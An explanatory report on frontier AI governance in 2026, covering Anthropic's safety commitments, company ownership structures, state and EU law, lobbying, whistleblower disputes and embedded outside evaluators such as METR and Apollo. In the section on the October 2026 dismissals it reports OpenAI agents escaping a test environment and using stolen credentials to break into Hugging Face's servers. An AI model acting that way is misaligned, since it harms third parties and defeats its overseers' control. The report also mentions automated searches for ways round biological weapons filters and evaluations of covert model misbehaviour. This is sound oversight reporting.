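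- **Outside review.** An independent reviewer must examine any risk report on such models if the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk.
- **Company plans.** Anthropic intends to record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for threats, and to pursue ambitious security projects. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it finished a related goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters. The company graded its own success.
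- **Conditional delay.** Anthropic must delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It must also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse.

The conditions for delay do not cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one cannot show that its models are safe. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case, but it has not promised to.

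On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would voluntarily wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a technology newsletter. The 14-day delay could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times (2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*), but it is well short of the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

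Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. If self-improving AI needs six more generations to become far more capable, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would add at most 84 days at their present length. Still, Anthropic accepted a delay that its rivals had not matched. In June it had supported a pause only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress across the industry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the October prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down alone, and that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to build better AI.

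The delay is therefore a small departure from the position that no company can slow down alone. Investors did not obviously object. Parekh notes that the company's newly listed shares rose by about 8% in early trading that day. But Anthropic can easily withdraw the promise. It called the waiting period an experiment, and its policy page, last updated on 2 December, still listed the July version as current.

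### What the ownership structures can block

OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted unusual structures to stop investors from overriding their missions. OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the for-profit arm from 2019, and early investors could earn at most 100 times their money. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without its employees, many of whom stood to profit from an upcoming share sale.

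In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The change removed the cap on profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions before allowing the change. On safety matters, directors must consider only the mission, and the foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release. This committee has more direct power over a release than anything in Anthropic's structure, though, judging by the 2023 episode, that power could be hard to use.

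According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. On most other matters, a single share held by the seven co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote. New shareholders therefore cannot force Anthropic to drop or adopt a safety measure.

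The trust cannot normally stop a model. Under the safety policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the risks are acceptable, then inform the board and the trust. The trust can veto the decision only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals create the danger anyway. In other cases, it would have to replace directors, who could then replace the chief executive. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the structure protects the mission better from outside investors than from insiders, who also own shares.

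Google DeepMind has no comparable protection. Its founders spent years negotiating for more independence within Google, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had failed.

### State and European law

California was the first American state to make safety frameworks a legal requirement. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties starting in January 2027.

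Under SB 53, California can penalize a company for breaking its framework, but the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic handles such duties in a separate compliance document, so its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, based on Mowshowitz's revenue figure of $16.8 billion for the quarter.

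The European Union's AI Act is stricter. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general models have had to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue. A voluntary code explains how to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

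No federal statute on frontier AI was in force in the United States in early December 2026. Members of Congress had made three major proposals that would each let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law, just as none of the biotechnology bills of 1977 and 1978 did.

### How the companies lobbied

Companies have often supported regulation in general while opposing particular laws. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. The next month TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had pressed European officials not to classify general models such as GPT-3 as high-risk. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI argued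 that the federal government should regulate this instead. The governor vetoed the bill.

OpenAI made a similar argument in June 2026, when Anthropic was discussing a coordinated pause, saying that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must set the rules (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The principle is reasonable, but it has little force while companies help defeat the laws governments propose. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has also given money to a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI.

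Anthropic has been friendlier to regulation, though not consistently. It asked for changes that weakened SB 1047 and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, and in 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the law would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said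 it would rewrite that wording.

The requirement to show imminent risk is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's experience. The company had abandoned its pause promise partly because tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous, and a government lawyer would face the same difficulty in court. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei publicly proposed a more demanding law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with compulsory audits, evaluators inside companies and a limit on how quickly a new model may help to build the next. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, and so remove its main stated reason for not slowing down further.

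## Dissent and outside inspection at AI companies

Congress has not required AI companies to admit inspectors. Apart from the companies' own reports, information about hazards inside them comes mainly from employees who speak out and evaluators the companies invite in.

### Timnit Gebru and Google, 2020

Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 she, the linguist Emily Bender and others submitted a paper on the dangers of large language models to a conference. They warned that the models used a lot of energy, picked up prejudices from more web text than anyone could check, and produced fluent writing that readers could mistake for understanding. Google was already using a language model in its search engine.

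In November a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would arrange a date to leave. On 2 December Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. It also objected to an email to colleagues in which she had criticized its diversity efforts. Gebru said that Google had fired her.

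Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said that Gebru and her coauthors had given internal reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks, and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. But missing references are normally a reason to revise a paper, and the conference's own referees could have asked for them. A former Google researcher said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of their literature reviews. Later that month, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for sensitive topics and had told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in one paper. This makes commercial pressure plausible, though it doesn't show who objected to Gebru's paper or why.

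The paper appeared in March 2021, so Google did not suppress the findings. By then Google had also dismissed Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company, and the team had lost both its leaders. The drug company that delayed Betty Dong's thyroid study had needed a contract to do so, whereas Google could rely on its ordinary authority as an employer.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

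In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused although his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that gave OpenAI similar powers and bore his signature. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Even if the company never carried out the threat, people deciding whether to speak had no way to know it wouldn't.

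That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them came from conduct that was still legal. They asked companies to stop banning criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to tolerate open criticism that protected trade secrets. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public after other routes had failed. All the signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

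OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, two months before the letter. In an interview that Mowshowitz summarizes in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner recalled writing a memo about protecting the company's models and methods from spies. He said he shared it with the board after a serious security incident and received an official warning for doing so. OpenAI said that he had leaked information and that it did not dismiss him for complaining to the board.

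OpenAI later published a policy on raising concerns. OpenAI says the policy prohibits retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. It says staff can also use an anonymous telephone line, which opened in April 2024. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, called the policy the most comprehensive public commitment by any frontier AI company. At the time, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs.

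### The dismissals of October 2026

The most recent dispute began with an accident that OpenAI revealed in July 2026. A group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, which published a detailed report in late August.

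In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what information was involved.

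Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems' behaviour. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

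Both accounts may be partly true. A company that has just had a security failure has good reason to control who sends out technical details, and an employee who tries to remove sensitive ones may misjudge which they are. But OpenAI could also have enforced a genuine confidentiality rule in a way that kept useful information from an evaluator. Without the messages or the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell which happened.

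The researchers also feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged their former colleagues from disagreeing openly. This is plausible whoever was right about the policy. Staff now know that three colleagues lost their jobs over sharing information, but they can learn little from the public explanation about what they may safely tell an evaluator.

### Whom the law protects

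California's SB 53 protects employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The threshold for such a risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

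These provisions leave out most product engineers, contractors, and anyone who goes to a journalist. California's general employment law protects a wider range of staff, but mainly when they report a suspected breach of the law. The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They protect contractors and former employees, and in some circumstances people who go to the press.

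SB 53 would probably not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI, and no public evidence shows that he was reporting a specific catastrophic danger. The law gives a safety researcher more protection for a formal complaint to the attorney general than for a frank answer to an evaluator working in the same office.

### What public disputes leave out

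Some disputes are more likely than others to become public. The people in these cases were mostly well-known researchers who could find other work, or were willing to lose a lot of money. Someone with a work visa, a mortgage and unsold shares might make the same complaint and then drop it. Companies also say little about individual employees, so the public often hears the employee's account in more detail. OpenAI published its explanation of the October dismissals the morning after the researchers posted their letter, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

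Silence is even harder to interpret. An employee may say nothing because a manager fixed the problem, because he thinks the risk is small, because he signed an agreement or because he is afraid. Until Vox published OpenAI's old exit terms, outsiders could not tell an employee who had left content from one who had signed the terms reluctantly.

A researcher could estimate how much criticism the agreements suppressed by counting public criticisms from OpenAI's former staff before and after those terms changed in May 2024, and making the same count for other companies' former staff. The estimate would be rough, because OpenAI was also in the news for other reasons that month, but it would be more informative than another single case.

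### The terms for evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators don't have to wait for an employee to come forward. In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. AI companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

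Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, describes the company's arrangement with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, using company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. The company can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the METR employees' reports. Its other evaluators, the biological risk specialist SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

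OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a defined task:

- **Apollo Research**, which tests models for deception, is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers or actions. It also expects to test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.
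- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

The terms differ considerably, even within OpenAI:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people, with continuing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
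| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and past records |
| What the company can keep out of a report | Confidential information, through narrow redactions | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
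| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Whether the company made any, and whether conclusions depended on them | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

If a new model misbehaves while OpenAI is using it internally, Transluce can tell OpenAI but not the public. This restriction matters because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce employees who take part, and it decides on any request for further access. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to publish which requests OpenAI refused. Disagreements can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which will receive the unredacted report.

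Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), lets Apollo publish something it learned in a conversation with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also means that if an employee describes a problem that left no written record, Apollo can't include it in the report unless OpenAI confirms it. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

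OpenAI can ask its evaluators to delay publication. In September it published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before a report appears (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that an attacker could use. It is harder to justify for a finding about how a company trains its models, because outsiders can't exploit the finding and the company may need months to change its training.

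Transluce and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. METR also took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic. Goodfire is less clearly independent, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

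AI safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme fell far short of its promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI did at least agree to let evaluators describe such limits publicly; otherwise, readers could mistake an inconclusive report for a reassuring one.

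### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic is the best test so far of what an evaluator with extensive access can find and publish. The report, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and analyzed data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

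METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the figure fell to 1.4 times. This may be because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but was very unsure of this.

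METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can therefore check little of METR's reasoning. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

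Anthropic's reason serves both safety and business, as did OpenAI's reasons for withholding the details of GPT-4. Anthropic did show the evidence to an inspector bound by confidentiality, which a company concerned only with hiding bad news would have avoided. But the result doesn't fit well with its description of its redaction rights as narrow. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which the redactions generally removed nothing important to the conclusions.

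The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous, and other experts might have read it differently. METR says that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to combine them. Cotra (2026) had warned of this problem in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so an evaluator can't simply verify a company's claims as an accountant verifies figures, and researchers need to see the evidence to work out what the standards should be.

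METR's access revealed something that outsiders could not have found in public documents. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a substantial speed-up from AI but put it below a doubling. METR also read the private version, which was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below a twofold speed-up, and that the company said the true figure could plausibly be higher than twofold. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

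Anthropic's estimate of 1.97 was below two, and the company privately thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. This mattered because a doubling was part of the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But it disagreed with the company about more than wording, because it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

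METR (2026) had also criticized Anthropic's February risk report, finding in a May review that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It then issued an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly. An evaluator without legal power can therefore get a company to improve its arguments, at least when the company wants the evaluator's approval.

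### Embedded evaluators and biosafety committees

A biosafety committee has more power over an experiment than METR has over a model. Under the NIH guidelines, many experiments can't begin until the committee approves them, and the institution must report serious accidents and violations to the NIH, which can suspend or withdraw its funding. METR can publish a warning, but it can't stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model. The same is true of OpenAI's four evaluators.

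The committees are less independent in other ways. The university or company being inspected appoints the members, and today only two of them must come from outside. METR's staff have a separate employer, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this is not enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people. And Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted METR, as Gyges points out, whereas a bank can't send away its government examiners.

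A committee's power to stop work is of little use if it doesn't know what work is being done. UCSF's biosafety committee learned about the uncertified plasmid from rumours, months after the researchers had used it. An evaluator working in the building with access to internal records might have found out sooner. Cambridge's 1981 agreement with Biogen gave the city both information and power. The city chose its own committee, inspected the plant every year and could have refused to let the company expand.

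OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce comes closest to this combination. Transluce's unredacted findings go to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which can halt a model's release. But the foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so the committee that would have to act on a warning represents one of the company's largest shareholders.
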